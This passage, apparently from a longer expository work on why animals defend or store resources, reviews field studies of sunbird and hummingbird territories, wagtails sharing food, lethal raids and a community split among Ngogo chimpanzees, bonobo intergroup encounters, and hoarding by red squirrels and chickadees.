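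Territorial males lost an average of 8% of this potential nectar to rivals, while males without territories lost between 36% and 46%. The range is wide because many birds were unmarked, so Gill and Wolf couldn't always tell whether the previous visitor was a rival or the same bird. They calculated that these losses forced territorial males to feed for 17% longer each day, and males without territories for 72% longer. Females without territories lost even more and had to more than double their feeding time.

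Without competition, the undefended flowers would have given males 4.4 microlitres per visit, slightly more than the 3.9 from the defended ones. After losses to competition, territorial males got about 3.5 microlitres and the others only 2.7. So the owners' advantage did not come from having chosen more productive flowers.

The comparison has one important weakness. Gill and Wolf collected most of the data on territorial birds in 1973, a dry year, and most of the data on the others in 1975, which was wetter and had more flowers, so they couldn't separate the effect of defence from other differences between the years. This may not have exaggerated the benefit of defence, since many sunbirds crowded around the few flowers available in 1973, and a bird without a territory might have lost even more that year.

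The weather also allowed a test of the upper threshold. In 1975 a sunbird could get 2.7 microlitres from an undefended flower. In Gill and Wolf's earlier model, a territory had to provide 4.0 microlitres per flower to be worthwhile if the owner spent 2% of its time on defence, and 5.5 if it spent 3%. The simple budget gives similar answers, 4.0 and 5.3. Even without competition, the flowers would have provided only 4.4 on average, so a territory would rarely have been worth defending, and the birds generally didn't defend any. On occasional days when undefended flowers provided only 1 to 1.5 microlitres, some sunbirds did become territorial.

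This is better evidence than the saving of 6 kJ, because it explains why the same species defended flowers in one year and mostly ignored rivals in another. Few later studies measured the owner's share of the food so directly. *Resource defense and monopolization in a marked population of ruby-throated hummingbirds* notes that researchers often recorded the size of a territory or the effort spent defending it, but seldom how much of the food the owner kept for itself.

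### Wagtails that let a rival in

An owner can also respond to plentiful food by sharing it. Pied wagtails are small black-and-white birds that spend the winter in Britain. Nick Davies and Alasdair Houston studied some near Oxford that fed on insects the Thames washed onto its muddy banks. The Rattling Crow's *Pied Wagtail winter territories* (2024), a birdwatcher's account of the research, describes how an owner walks up one bank and down the other, eating insects as it goes. By the time it returns, the river has washed up more. If an intruder feeds ahead of the owner, the owner finds less to eat.

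Owners usually drove intruders away, but sometimes accepted one as a *satellite*, a second bird that fed on the territory and helped to defend it. The owner was generally an adult male and the satellite a female or young bird, which pointed its bill and tail upwards to appease him. Davies and Houston (1981) worked out what an owner gained and lost by tolerating a satellite, and found that owners were more likely to do so when food was abundant.

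When insects are scarce, the owner may need every one the satellite eats. It gives up less by sharing when insects are plentiful, because it can't eat them all before more arrive. It may also need more help defending the territory if the food attracts other wagtails. Where there is a glut, such as behind a plough or when many insects emerge at once, wagtails may stop defending territories and feed in loose flocks with little aggression. The same bird may therefore exclude a rival, share with it or ignore it, depending on the food supply.

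### What determines the size of a territory

A bird that defends a territory must also decide how large to make it. More flowers provide more nectar, but they take more effort to guard. The territory is the best size when one more flower would provide only as much energy as the bird would spend defending it.

Whether a territory should be larger in a rich place or a poor one depends on how much food the owner can use. Holy Cross describes two models by Thomas Schoener that give opposite answers because the benefits rise in different ways as the territory grows. Suppose that each square metre provides 10 units of food and that defending *A* square metres takes 0.004*A*² units. A bird that could use any amount of food should defend 1,250 square metres. If the food per square metre fell by half, the outer areas would no longer be worth guarding, and the bird should reduce its territory to 625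 square metres. But a bird that can use only 3,000 units a day needs just 300 square metres at first, and should double this to 600 when the food falls by half.

Rufous hummingbirds behave more like the bird with a limit. They migrate from the Pacific Northwest to Mexico and stop at mountain meadows to feed. In *Influence of Economics, Interspecific Competition, and Sexual Dimorphism on Territoriality* (1978), Kodric-Brown and Brown found that the birds' territories in Arizona varied a hundredfold in area but only fivefold in number of flowers. Owners seem to take as much ground as they need to get enough flowers.

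Experiments support this. When Carpenter, David Paton and Mark Hixon covered half the flowers in a hummingbird's territory with cloth, the owner expanded it, according to Stanford's *Optimally Foraging Hummers*. They also replaced the owner's usual perch with one attached to a sensitive scale that weighed the bird whenever it landed. In 1983 they reported that the hummingbirds settled on the territory size at which they gained weight fastest. The birds seemed to find this size by trial and error, enlarging or shrinking their territories from day to day. Daily weight gain is a good measure of foraging success for a migrant that needs fuel, and the researchers could record it without estimating how much energy flying uses.

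Territories in rich places may also be small because abundant food attracts rivals. In a 1979 study, J. P. Myers and colleagues found that sanderlings, which are small wading birds, had smaller territories where there was more prey and where there were more intruders. When the researchers controlled for both statistically, only the number of intruders was still related to territory size. In two experiments on reef fish, the fish defended less space when researchers added competitors but did not respond to changes in food. Black-chinned hummingbirds' territories also shrank when researchers increased the number of intruders and kept the food constant.

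Eberhard and Ewald (1994), in *Food availability, intrusion pressure and territory size*, reviewed this work and tried to separate the two causes in Anna's hummingbirds in California. They set out patches of 20 artificial flowers that released sugar water at a controlled rate. In each trial, two patches began with two to three times as much food as an owner needed, and on the third day they cut the supply to one. They measured a territory's size by the average distance from its centre that the owner chased intruders.

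Before the change, owners with more intruders defended smaller areas. The correlation was −0.69, and it remained strong after Eberhard and Ewald allowed for differences in food. Territory size had a weaker correlation with food, at −0.37, which was not statistically significant, partly because all the patches then had similar amounts of food. After the change, when food varied much more, neither food nor intruders correlated significantly with size across all the territories.

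Eberhard and Ewald suggested that plentiful food could make a territory larger or smaller, depending on how many intruders come at once. When they come one at a time, the owner of a rich patch benefits from stopping them well before they reach the flowers, so it should defend a wide area. When many come at once, the owner does better to stay close, because a long chase leaves the flowers open to the others. They found smaller territories where food was plentiful, but only when intruders were common and the owner had been there for three days.

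The experiment directly changed the food but not the number of intruders, so the evidence about intruders is still correlational. Other studies of nectar-feeding birds suggest that food matters more than intruders. Among New Holland honeyeaters in Australia, territory size depended on food and not on intruders. When Hixon and colleagues reduced the number of flowers available to rufous hummingbirds, the birds expanded their territories without spending more or less time on defence. Intruders can clearly limit territory size, and in some species they seem to matter more than food, but not in all.

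A lack of rivals may also explain an observation that seems to contradict the theory. Near a field station in Colorado, hummingbirds held unusually large territories in 1986, when nectar was extremely abundant. Nectar was abundant because hummingbirds were rare that year, and with few rivals, a large territory would have been easy to hold. Stanford instead attributes the large territories to males trying to improve their chances of finding a mate.

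But mating does affect which birds an owner chases. Lyon, Crandall and McKone, in *A Test of the Adaptiveness of Interspecific Territoriality in the Blue-Throated Hummingbird*, set up ten feeders close together, and the male that took them over drove out every hummingbird except females of his own species. Powers and McKee, in *The Effect of Food Availability on Time*, found that an owner of the same species excluded more birds of other species when food was restricted. It chased a high proportion of intruders of its own species whether food was restricted or not. An owner therefore seems to chase other species to protect its food, and probably chases its own species for mating as well as food.

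### When hummingbirds leave

The sunbirds Gill and Wolf studied used their territories to get a day's food in less time. Migrating rufous hummingbirds hold theirs for only about a week and use them to get as much fuel as they can each day. Carpenter and Hixon (1988), in *A New Function for Torpor*, reported that the birds typically arrive weighing 3.3 grams and gain 1.2 to 2.3 grams, nearly all fat, before they leave.

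Territories thus served different immediate ends, including rest, fuel for a journey and, in the blue-throated hummingbird, probably mating. As with the starlings and dung flies, both the convergence reading and the selection reading can explain this. The value of a territory depends heavily on circumstances. Gill later studied long-billed hermits in Costa Rica. These hummingbirds visit flowers along a regular route without defending them. Bostrom's qualification about agents with no easy way to gather more resources applies here too, because a bird may need nectar badly and still gain nothing by trying to control the flowers.

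Carpenter and Hixon closely followed one young male rufous hummingbird in the Sierra Nevada. He took over a good patch from a Costa's hummingbird on 17 August 1983, but lost weight for two days because heavy rain kept him from feeding. After that he spent about a third of the day feeding and only 3% of it chasing rivals.

On the evening of 23 August the hummingbird weighed 4.6 grams, of which about 1.8 grams was fat. He settled on an exposed branch and went into *torpor*, a state in which a bird's body temperature falls and it uses very little energy. Biologists had thought that hummingbirds did this only when they were short of energy. Carpenter and Hixon calculated that he lost about 0.04 grams of fat that night, and that staying warm there would have used 0.37 grams. They concluded that he was saving fuel for the journey. At 5:50 the next morning he flew south, leaving a territory of more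 than 3,000 flowers.

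## Killing for territory: the Ngogo chimpanzees

Male chimpanzees defend many square kilometres of forest together, and they sometimes kill neighbours they catch near the border, while a hummingbird can often drive a rival from its flowers with a short chase. Researchers have followed one community at Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park, since 1995. Its members killed many of their neighbours and took over some of their land. Later the community split, and one of the two new groups began killing members of the other. Researchers could count births and deaths at Ngogo, whereas Gill and Wolf measured the energy and time a sunbird saved by holding a territory.

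### Why most attacks are one-sided

Chimpanzee groups typically number about 50, according to Prothom Alo's *Scientists stunned as chimpanzees turn on friends in killing spree*. Males stay in the community of their birth, while most females move to another when they mature. The whole community rarely gathers in one place. Its members feed in parties that form and break up through the day, but *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* reports that on patrol they stay close together and travel silently towards the border.

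A patrol may therefore meet a neighbour who is almost alone. Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014), in *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*, compiled 152 observed, inferred or suspected killings by chimpanzees and found that attackers typically outnumbered their victims by about eight to one. With that advantage an attacker runs little risk, so a territory can be economically defendable even when defending it means killing. Killing a male immediately weakens his group's defence of its fruit trees, but the killers gain land later, and only if the group becomes too weak to keep them out.

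### What the 2009 expansion brought

Between 1998 and 2008, the Ngogo chimpanzees killed 21 members of neighbouring groups. Thirteen of the victims lived to the northeast, and in 2009 the Ngogo chimpanzees took 6.4 square kilometres there. This enlarged their territory by 22%, from about 29 square kilometres to about 35.5.

*Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) compares births and infant deaths before and after the expansion. The chimpanzees began using the new land in June 2009, but the second period starts eight months later because that is how long a chimpanzee pregnancy lasts.

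| | Three years before | Three years after |
|---|---|---|
| Births | 15 | 37 |
| Risk that an infant dies before age three | 41% | 8% |
| Expected offspring reaching age three, for a female who lives to 50 | 2.2 | 7.4 |

A group with more females, or more females of prime breeding age, would have more births anyway. Wood and colleagues allowed for this and estimated that a female was 2.3 times as likely to give birth in a given year after the expansion (95% credible interval 1.3 to 4.0). Because the increases in births and survival multiply, as in Sober's formula for fitness, the number of surviving offspring more than tripled.

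Having 22% more land could double the birth rate because a female has to feed herself before she can support a pregnancy. For example, if she gets 100 units of energy a day and needs 80 for her own upkeep, she has 20 left for reproduction. If a larger territory gives her 122 units, she has 42 left, more than twice as much. Wood and colleagues didn't report how much the females ate, but they cite earlier research showing that a female primate's fertility depends strongly on her energy supply.

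They checked two other explanations. One was that the forest had become more productive, since earlier work at Ngogo had found a long-term rise in fruit. But the proportion of trees in fruit each month was no higher in the three years after than in the three years before. If the chimpanzees had more to eat, it was probably because they had more trees or less competition at each one.

The other explanation was that infant deaths had sped up later births. A chimpanzee who loses her infant starts ovulating again sooner, so a group that loses many infants can have many births. Fewer infants died after the expansion, which should have slowed the next births. The deaths before the expansion might still have left unusually many females ready to conceive, but Wood and colleagues found that this did not explain the increase in births either.

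The study covers one group and one expansion, with no comparison to a similar group that did not expand. The estimates for infant survival are also very uncertain. Infants' estimated hazard of death was 5.7 times as high before the expansion as after it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 21.5.

The years before the expansion may also have been unusually bad. Females barely replace themselves if those who live to 50 have only 2.2 offspring that reach age three, since some of those offspring die before adulthood. But Ngogo had 154 chimpanzees in early 2010, about three times the typical number. It could hardly have grown so large if females had always reproduced so slowly, so the comparison with those years probably exaggerates the long-term benefit of the extra land.

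The study also cannot separate the effect of having more land from that of having fewer enemies. Chimpanzees from other groups often kill infants, and the neighbours were less able to do this after losing so many members. Wood and colleagues suggest that better-fed mothers and weaker neighbours may both have helped infants survive.

Males did nearly all the killing, while the study measured benefits to females. Wood and colleagues point out that Ngogo males fathered all the group's infants, so the males benefited too. But Brown's objection to Wynne-Edwards applies here, because a male who stayed away from the fighting could also father some of the extra infants. The objection is weaker when attackers face little risk, since a male then gains little by staying away. A stronger test would be to check whether the males who joined the most attacks also fathered the most infants.

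### One community becomes two

The Ngogo community kept growing, to nearly 200 members. It had a Western and a Central cluster, but chimpanzees moved between them, mated across them and fought outsiders together. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 years of observations to trace how the community split.

Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a 'civil war'* dates the first obvious break to 24 June 2015. Aaron Sandel was watching a Western party when it heard Central chimpanzees nearby. Normally the two would have mingled, but the Western chimpanzees went quiet and then fled, and the Central ones chased them. The two sides avoided each other for the next six weeks, according to Michigan Public's *What a chimpanzee 'civil war' can teach us* (2026).

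Mating between the clusters had apparently stopped producing infants by then. The environmental news site Mongabay reports that a female conceived the last infant with parents from both clusters in March 2015. Patrols, mostly by Western chimpanzees, began in 2016, and by 2017 the middle of the old territory had become a border. The split was complete in 2018, with 83 chimpanzees in the Western group and 107 in the Central group, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community*.

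Over the next seven years, Western chimpanzees attacked the Central group 24 times and killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants. The real number of deaths is probably higher, since another 14 adolescent and adult Central males disappeared without showing signs of illness. Mongabay puts the killing rate at the equivalent of 3,376 deaths per 100,000 chimpanzees a year, compared with a median of about 100 in other populations. Sandel told Live Science that the attacks continued in 2025 and 2026 (*Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'*).

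Some of the victims had been close to members of the other group. *What can a chimpanzee civil war teach us about ourselves?* (Dunn, 2026) includes a 2013 photograph of two friends, Morton and Garrison, sitting together. Garrison ended up in the Western group and Morton in the Central one, and in 2024 Western chimpanzees killed Morton.

The smaller group did the killing, which is surprising because larger groups of chimpanzees normally outcompete smaller ones. But a group's total size matters less if its members are scattered. When Western chimpanzees killed a Central male named Basie in 2019, about 13 of them arrived together and ten attacked him on the ground (Larson, 2026, *Why chimp friends turned into foes in an unprecedented 'civil war'*). Arizona State University's *Rare, violent rift discovered in Ngogo chimpanzee group from 'Chimp Empire'* (2026) describes the Western group as more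 cohesive than the Central group and reports that it has pushed the Central group out of much of the territory they once shared.

The Western group has therefore gained land by killing, as the whole community did in 2009. Its males were very unlikely to be killing their own young, because researchers began to see regular infant killings in 2021, and every infant of known parentage conceived since March 2015 had both parents in the same group. Counting births in the Western group, as Wood and colleagues did for the earlier expansion, would help show whether the new land has also led to more surviving offspring.

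### Why the community may have split

Sandel and colleagues are less sure why the community split than when. Five adult males and one adult female died in 2014, probably of a respiratory illness, and some of the males had connected the two clusters. A new alpha male took over in 2015, and an epidemic killed another 25 chimpanzees in 2017. The researchers also consider competition for food and mates, and the community's size, as possible causes.

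John Mitani, who has studied Ngogo since 1995, suggested that the chimpanzees "perhaps" became victims of their own success when the group grew too large. This is plausible because a party of 30 empties a fig tree faster than a party of ten and has to travel to the next one sooner, and a chimpanzee can groom only so many companions in a day. If size contributed to the split, the 2009 expansion may have too, since many births and few infant deaths followed it. But Ngogo was very large for years before it split, and researchers have no similar group of ordinary size to compare it with.

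Researchers also disagree about food. Sandel told Mongabay that his initial hunch was that the chimpanzees were not short of it, though his team is still investigating. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The largest known group of wild chimpanzees splits up*, the psychologist Miquel Llorente cautions that the proposed causes were inferred from correlations. He suggests that the energy and social effort of living in such a large group may have come to outweigh the benefits of cooperation. Ana María Fidalgo, who heads Spain's primatology association, adds that the study covers females much less than males. This gap is large because where females feed affects where males can find mates.

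Sandel and colleagues favour what they call the *relational dynamics hypothesis*, that changes in relationships can be enough to divide a community and lead to collective violence. Michael Wilson, who led the 2014 study of killings, agrees that relationships matter but asks what made them change. The two views are compatible. Particular chimpanzees may have stopped treating one another as allies because their friendships ended, while selection may have favoured hostility towards outsiders because groups compete for land and mates.

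The only other recorded split happened at Gombe, in Tanzania, in the 1970s. Over four years, males of one faction killed all six males of the other and one adult female. Jane Goodall's team had been giving the Gombe chimpanzees bananas, so some primatologists doubted that the split was natural. Nobody fed the chimpanzees at Ngogo, but in both places males who had linked the two sides died and the alpha male changed before the violence began.

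### Adaptation or human disturbance

The argument over Gombe is part of a wider dispute about why chimpanzees kill each other. The adaptive view is that selection favoured a tendency to kill rivals when the risk is low, because killers gain land, food or mates. The *human impact hypothesis* is that people cause most of the killing by feeding chimpanzees, cutting down their forest or otherwise disturbing them.

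Wilson and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other using records collected over five decades from 18 chimpanzee and four bonobo communities, according to Arizona State University's *Study finds lethal aggression is natural in chimpanzees*. If disturbance caused the killing, the most disturbed communities should have killed the most. Wilson and colleagues found no relationship between killing rates and measures of human impact. They concluded that the evidence fitted the adaptive explanations and did not support the human impact hypothesis.

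The anthropologist Brian Ferguson disagrees. In *Chimpanzees, War, and History* (2023), he examines the circumstances of every reported killing and argues that human impact led to the killing of adults from other groups. Earlier, in Scientific American's *Anthropologist Brian Ferguson Challenges Claim that Chimp Violence is Adaptive*, he objected to broad generalisations, arguing that researchers have to study human impact in its local historical detail. A single score for disturbance might not show, for example, that logging had driven one group into another's range shortly before a killing.

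His objection has some force, especially with only 18 chimpanzee communities to compare. But case histories also have a weakness, because people have affected most places where chimpanzees live, and a researcher who looks for a disturbance before each killing will often find one. To show that disturbance led to the killings, the researcher also has to look at similar disturbances that weren't followed by a killing.

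The two sides partly agree. In *Born to Live*, Ferguson distinguishes two adaptive explanations. One is that chimpanzees will kill a neighbouring male whenever they can do so safely, even if the groups have no current conflict, because his death weakens a future competitor. The other is that they fight to protect food. Ferguson accepts the second up to a point, but thinks competition for food becomes deadly because of human impact. He also grants, in Scientific American's *Anthropologist Finds Flaw in Claim that Chimp Raids Are "Adaptive"*, that conflict over resources is adaptive in a broad sense. So the main disagreement is whether chimpanzees would often kill their neighbours if people left them alone.

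Ngogo is probably the hardest case for Ferguson to explain. Its chimpanzees kill often, although they live in relatively undisturbed forest with no human settlements along their border. People did affect the site by causing the 2017 epidemic, which may have cut some of the last ties between the two clusters. But the clusters had started avoiding each other in 2015, and the 21 earlier killings were over by 2008.

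Wood and colleagues argue that their results support the adaptive view. The results show that killing can be followed by a large reproductive gain, but a present benefit doesn't establish why a behaviour evolved. The births at Ngogo are compatible with selection for a specific tendency to kill outsiders, or for more general abilities that chimpanzees use both in killing and for other purposes, such as forming alliances and judging when an opponent is outnumbered.

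### Bonobos that mix with their neighbours

Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, and also live in communities with several males and females. But when two bonobo communities meet, they often feed together, groom one another and share food. Some nest near each other overnight. *Close encounters of the friendly kind* (Grueter and Pozzi, 2025) found reports of tolerant or friendly encounters between groups in 68 primate species, and lists bonobos among 22 in which encounters are mostly peaceful. Chimpanzees are among the 68 because females sometimes make peaceful visits to neighbouring communities.

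In *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026) observed 13 zoo groups of bonobos and nine of chimpanzees. They found no overall difference in how often the two species were aggressive, but female bonobos attacked males more often than female chimpanzees did. All the conflicts were within groups, so they can't show how either species would treat its neighbours. *Origins of violence* reports that, across primates, species in which mild aggression is more common are not more likely to kill.

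Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues (2026) have now described a bonobo encounter that ended in a death, in *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos*. The two communities involved, at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had met regularly in the preceding months. On 6 August 2024, members of both were feeding in and around a fruiting vine. Four females and one male from the larger community chased Rose, a female from the other, and attacked her on the ground. Fifteen minutes later, a six-year-old from the attackers' community was carrying Rose's 52-day-old infant, Rouille.

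The juvenile's adolescent brother took Rouille, swung her about and dropped her. The siblings' mother then carried Rouille and tried to put her to her nipple, though she may no longer have had milk. Rouille died the next day, and the siblings' mother carried the body for two more days. Observers never saw Rose try to get her infant back.

Gareta García and colleagues think that Rouille's death was a by-product of the attack on her mother. Nobody saw the attackers target the infant, and the female who carried her longest seemed to be caring for her. Competition for the fruit probably helped start the fight, though the researchers could not see exactly what set it off. The two communities stayed together for the rest of the day and nested near each other that night. The encounter shows that bonobos can attack neighbours near food, and possibly over it, but it doesn't resemble the raids at Ngogo.

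### Food and grouping

Chimpanzees and bonobos live on opposite sides of the Congo River. Bryon and colleagues describe a common explanation for why they differ. Food in chimpanzee habitats is irregularly distributed, which increases competition, while bonobos have abundant, more evenly spread food and don't have to share their forests with gorillas. Bonobo females can therefore stay together and form alliances against aggressive males.

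Grouping also affects how risky it is to attack. Where food is scattered, chimpanzees often feed alone or in small parties, so a patrol can find a neighbour alone. If bonobos can feed in larger parties, an attacker will usually face several opponents. Both species could then be responding to the same trade-off between the risk of attacking and any benefit from more land.

Bonobos may also benefit from their neighbours. Grueter and Pozzi suggest that groups can gain by using each other's food, finding mates or defending resources together. Suppose fruit ripens in one community's range in March and in its neighbour's in June. If each lets the other in, both can eat in both months without guarding either range. Bonobo communities meet more often when food is abundant, which is also when pied wagtails are more willing to accept a satellite.

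Ngogo shows that food shortage can't be the whole explanation. The zoologist Liran Samuni told Live Science that Kibale is a rich environment where chimpanzees live long lives at high density, and that Ngogo was among the most violent communities even before it split. A rich forest can support many males close to many neighbours, which gives them more chances to attack. The distribution of food may therefore matter more than the amount.

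Female alliances are not a complete explanation either, since most of Rose's attackers were female. Comparing two species can't separate the effect of food from that of their other differences, but comparing bonobo populations might help. According to Grueter and Pozzi, peaceful encounters are more common at Kokolopori and Wamba than at LuiKotale and Lomako. If food and party size explain why bonobos tolerate their neighbours, both should also differ between those sites.

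## Storing food for winter: red squirrels, chickadees and jays

Chimpanzees defend fruit trees but don't need to store fruit, because they can find something to eat all year. North American red squirrels in the Yukon live mainly on white spruce seeds, and they have only a few weeks each autumn to gather ripe cones before the cones dry out, open and drop their seeds. A squirrel has to collect cones by about September to eat spruce seeds in February.

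### Larders and scattered caches

Animals that store food do so in two main ways. *Larder-hoarders* keep many items in one place, while *scatter-hoarders* hide one or a few items in each of many places.

A red squirrel stores fresh cones in a midden, a large heap of cone scales left over from years of meals. Donald (2010), in *Intraspecific cache pilferage by larder-hoarding red squirrels (Tamiasciurus hudsonicus) in Kluane, Yukon*, explains that the heap is cool and damp, which stops the cones from opening and losing their seeds. The owner also spends little energy looking for food in the cold. But other animals can easily see a midden, so the owner has to defend it all year.

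*Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae* (2025) describes how chickadees, small North American birds closely related to the great tit, store each seed in a separate place. A thief that finds one seed gets only that seed. But a chickadee can't guard thousands of hiding places, and it has to find them again.

### When storing beats stealing

When a bird hides a seed, a flockmate that stores nothing can eat it without the effort of storing food. In 1978 Malte Andersson and John Krebs worked out when hoarding could evolve despite *pilferage*, the theft of stored food by other animals. They concluded that the hoarder must be more likely than others to recover what it stores, by enough to make up for the effort of storing it.

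In a simple version, a stored seed is worth *G* in winter and storing it costs *C*, which includes giving up the chance to eat it now. The hoarder recovers it with probability *p*, and each flockmate finds it with probability *q*. The hoarder gains *pG* − *C* on average and each flockmate gains *qG*, so the hoarder does better than its flockmates only if

(*p* − *q*)*G* > *C*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stored seed is worth 10 units in a flock of ten and storing it uses up 2. The hoarder's chance of getting the seed must then be more than 20 percentage points higher than any flockmate's. Suppose also that 15% of seeds rot or stay hidden.

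| Who eats the other 85% | Hoarder's net gain per seed | Gain per seed for each thief |
|---|---|---|
| Hoarder 40%, nine flockmates 5% each | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Hoarder 40%, one flockmate 45% | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| All ten birds 8.5% each | −1.15 | 0.85 |

In the top row, the flock steals more seeds than the hoarder recovers, but hoarding still does better than stealing because nine birds share the stolen food. When a single thief takes the same amount, stealing does better. In the bottom row, the flock gets 8.5 units of food and hoarding uses 2, yet the bird that did the hoarding ends up worse off. Brown's objection to Wynne-Edwards applies here too.

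*A game theoretical model of the evolution of food hoarding* (Smulders, 1998) sets a looser condition for group-living birds such as tits. In its model, hoarding can evolve without memory or any other special means of finding the food again. This is plausible where storing takes little effort. If it took only 0.5 units, the hoarder in the bottom row would gain 0.35 per seed. It would still do worse than its flockmates, but better than birds in flocks where none stored food, and selection acts across the whole population, not only within a flock.

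### The Yukon larders

Researchers have studied the red squirrels near Kluane Lake since 1987, tagging each animal and following it for life. In autumn 2008 Donald counted cones in sample squares on each midden and scaled the counts up to the midden's full area. The middens held an average of 6,938 cones, ranging from 27 to 29,485.

Nearly two thirds of those cones came from earlier years. The spruces produced few cones in 2008, and on the site where squirrels got no extra food, the average store fell from about 8,200 cones in autumn to 90 in spring. A store that looks too big for one winter may therefore be a reserve for the next poor crop.

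Donald used the fates of 35 squirrels on that site to estimate how the size of a squirrel's store affected its survival. The estimated risk of dying over the winter was 100% for a squirrel with no cones and 8.1% for one with 7,795 cones, roughly an average store. These estimates come from a single winter and hold age constant. Age also mattered a good deal, since four of the 11 squirrels that died were at least four years old and had more than 10,000 cones each.

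At Donald's other study site, the researchers hung buckets of peanut butter over most middens through the winter. Among the squirrels that got it, the number of stored cones no longer predicted survival. We would expect this if cones help because squirrels eat them. The result makes it less likely that stored cones predict survival only because strong squirrels are better at both gathering cones and surviving, though the sample was again small.

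LaMontagne, Williams and colleagues (2013) covered four years of poor cone crops in *Linking intraspecific variation in territory size, cone supply, and survival*. They found that hoard size predicted winter survival better than territory size did, and that the number of cones growing on the territory didn't predict it at all. But lynx can still kill a squirrel with a large hoard, and Stan Boutin, an ecologist who has long worked on the project, told Yukon News in *Kluane squirrel observatory yields ever more surprises* that the link between stored cones and survival was not very good.

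Stored food also affects breeding. When an owner dies, another squirrel takes over the midden and its contents. According to the University of Guelph's *In the Squirrel World, Prime Real Estate is Determined By Previous Owner* (2019), a midden that belonged to a male holds about 1,300 more cones than one that belonged to a female, enough food for 17 more days. A female that takes over a well-stocked midden breeds earlier, and her young survive better. She did not gather those cones, so her skill at hoarding can't explain the benefit, although stronger females may win better middens.

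The same figures imply that a squirrel eats about 76 cones a day. At that rate, 7,795 cones would last a little over three months, much less than a Yukon winter. Even though squirrels also eat mushrooms and spruce buds, an average larder doesn't look excessive.

### Breeding before the food arrives

White spruces near Kluane produce an enormous crop of cones every four to seven years, and few or none in most of the years between. Biologists often explain such crops by *satiation*, which occurs when an organism stops acquiring a resource although more is available. Lean years keep the number of seed-eaters low, and then the trees produce more seeds than the survivors can eat. This explanation works best if squirrels can't multiply until after the food has arrived.

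Boutin, Wauters and colleagues found in *Anticipatory reproduction and population growth in seed predators* (2006) that American and Eurasian tree squirrels produce more young before a large seed crop, while the cones are still developing. *Phenotype–environment mismatch errors enhance lifetime fitness in wild red squirrels* (Petrullo, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) followed more than 1,000 Yukon females over 31 years. Litters averaged 3.0 pups in ordinary years and 3.5 before a large crop. Mothers that had at least three pups before a large crop added an average of 2.11 young to the breeding population that year, compared with 1.07 for mothers with smaller litters.

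A female that did not respond before a large crop lost about 30% of her lifetime reproductive success. Having a large litter in a poor year did not detectably harm the mother, though her pups grew more slowly and were less likely to survive their first winter. Petrullo and colleagues argue that selection has therefore favoured females that respond too readily.

Extra food alone doesn't explain the females' response. Scientific American's *Red Squirrels Plan Ahead for Babies* reported that when Boutin's team gave some squirrels extra food, the number and size of their litters didn't change. Petrullo and colleagues also found no link between litter size and the number of stored cones. They suspect that hormone-like chemicals in the spruces act on the squirrels' bodies. First-time mothers misjudged the coming crop less often than experienced ones, so the response doesn't seem to depend on learning.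 A squirrel can thus prepare for a harvest months away without knowing that it is coming.

The squirrels only partly prepare for large crops. *Seed masting causes fluctuations in optimum litter size and lag load* reports that litters before these crops were still well below the best size, which Petrullo and colleagues put at 5.2 pups. As a result, more cones escaped the squirrels.

### Mothers that give up their larders

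A young squirrel needs its own midden to get through the winter, and it can't drive out an adult. Boutin told the UAF Geophysical Institute in Alaska that some mothers leave their territory to one of their young and move to a vacant one nearby. Other mothers take over a second territory in autumn and give it to a pup the following year.

*Post-weaning parental care increases fitness but is not heritable* reports that mothers that handed over a territory had a relative fitness of 1.18 for the year, compared with 0.96 for the others. Mothers were more likely to hand one over after a year with little food and before a good autumn crop, when they had the best chance of filling another larder. The behaviour showed no detectable genetic variation, and a mother that did it one year was no more likely to do it again. Selection probably can't make it more common now, but it may have acted in the past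 on how females respond to food and vacant territories.

A mother squirrel that gives away her winter food has goals besides owning as much as possible. On the convergence reading, one of them is the survival of her young, which sometimes outweighs keeping the larder. The selection reading explains why she would have both goals, and why the balance between them should depend on the food supply.

### Theft, and how chickadees remember

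To measure theft, Donald pushed a small painted pin into each of 9,900 cones on 66 middens, using a different colour for each squirrel, and returned the next spring with metal detectors. Of the 51 squirrels that had survived, seven had stolen cones. Stolen cones made up an estimated 0.3% of all stored cones.

This rate may be slightly too low, because Donald excluded pins on the middens of squirrels that had died. In a separate experiment, Donald caught 44 owners and held each for two hours a short distance from its midden. Other squirrels intruded in 31 of the trials and usually took food. The squirrels that stole were less likely to survive the winter. Neighbours clearly will steal, so the owner's presence probably explains much of the low rate. Defence doesn't work equally well everywhere, since a similar study in Vermont estimated that red squirrels stole 26% of stored cones.

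Scatter-hoarders lose much more. Donald cites an estimate that animals storing food for long periods lose between 2% and 30% of it to thieves each day. At 2% a day, just over half the food would remain after a month. At 30%, only 8% would remain after a week, and storing food for the winter would not work. But researchers measured many of these rates with food they had hidden themselves, and animals may choose better hiding places.

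Memory can give a scatter-hoarder the advantage that Andersson and Krebs's model requires. Biologists have known for over 40 years that chickadees and tits can remember where they hid food (Smulders and Cheng, 2025, *What is the nature of cache memory in Parids?*). This memory depends on the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory for places.

*Barcode activity in a recurrent network model of the hippocampus* (2026) describes an experiment in which black-capped chickadees hid sunflower seeds in a grid of identical compartments, each covered by a rubber flap. When a bird hid a seed, a small set of neurons in its hippocampus fired in a pattern particular to that cache. The researchers called this pattern a barcode, and a very similar one appeared when the bird retrieved the seed. The paper also presents a computer model of how a network of neurons could use such barcodes to store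 separate memories efficiently.

Smulders and Cheng point out that the barcode seems to return only once the bird has started to retrieve the seed. This suggests that the place prompts the memory, and that the bird doesn't recall a list of locations before setting out. Such a memory would still give the bird an advantage over flockmates that never saw the seed hidden. Spatial memory may also affect where birds store food, since *Individual variation in spatial reference memory influences cache site choice* (2025) links the two in a wild bird.

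### A drive to hoard or a plan for tomorrow

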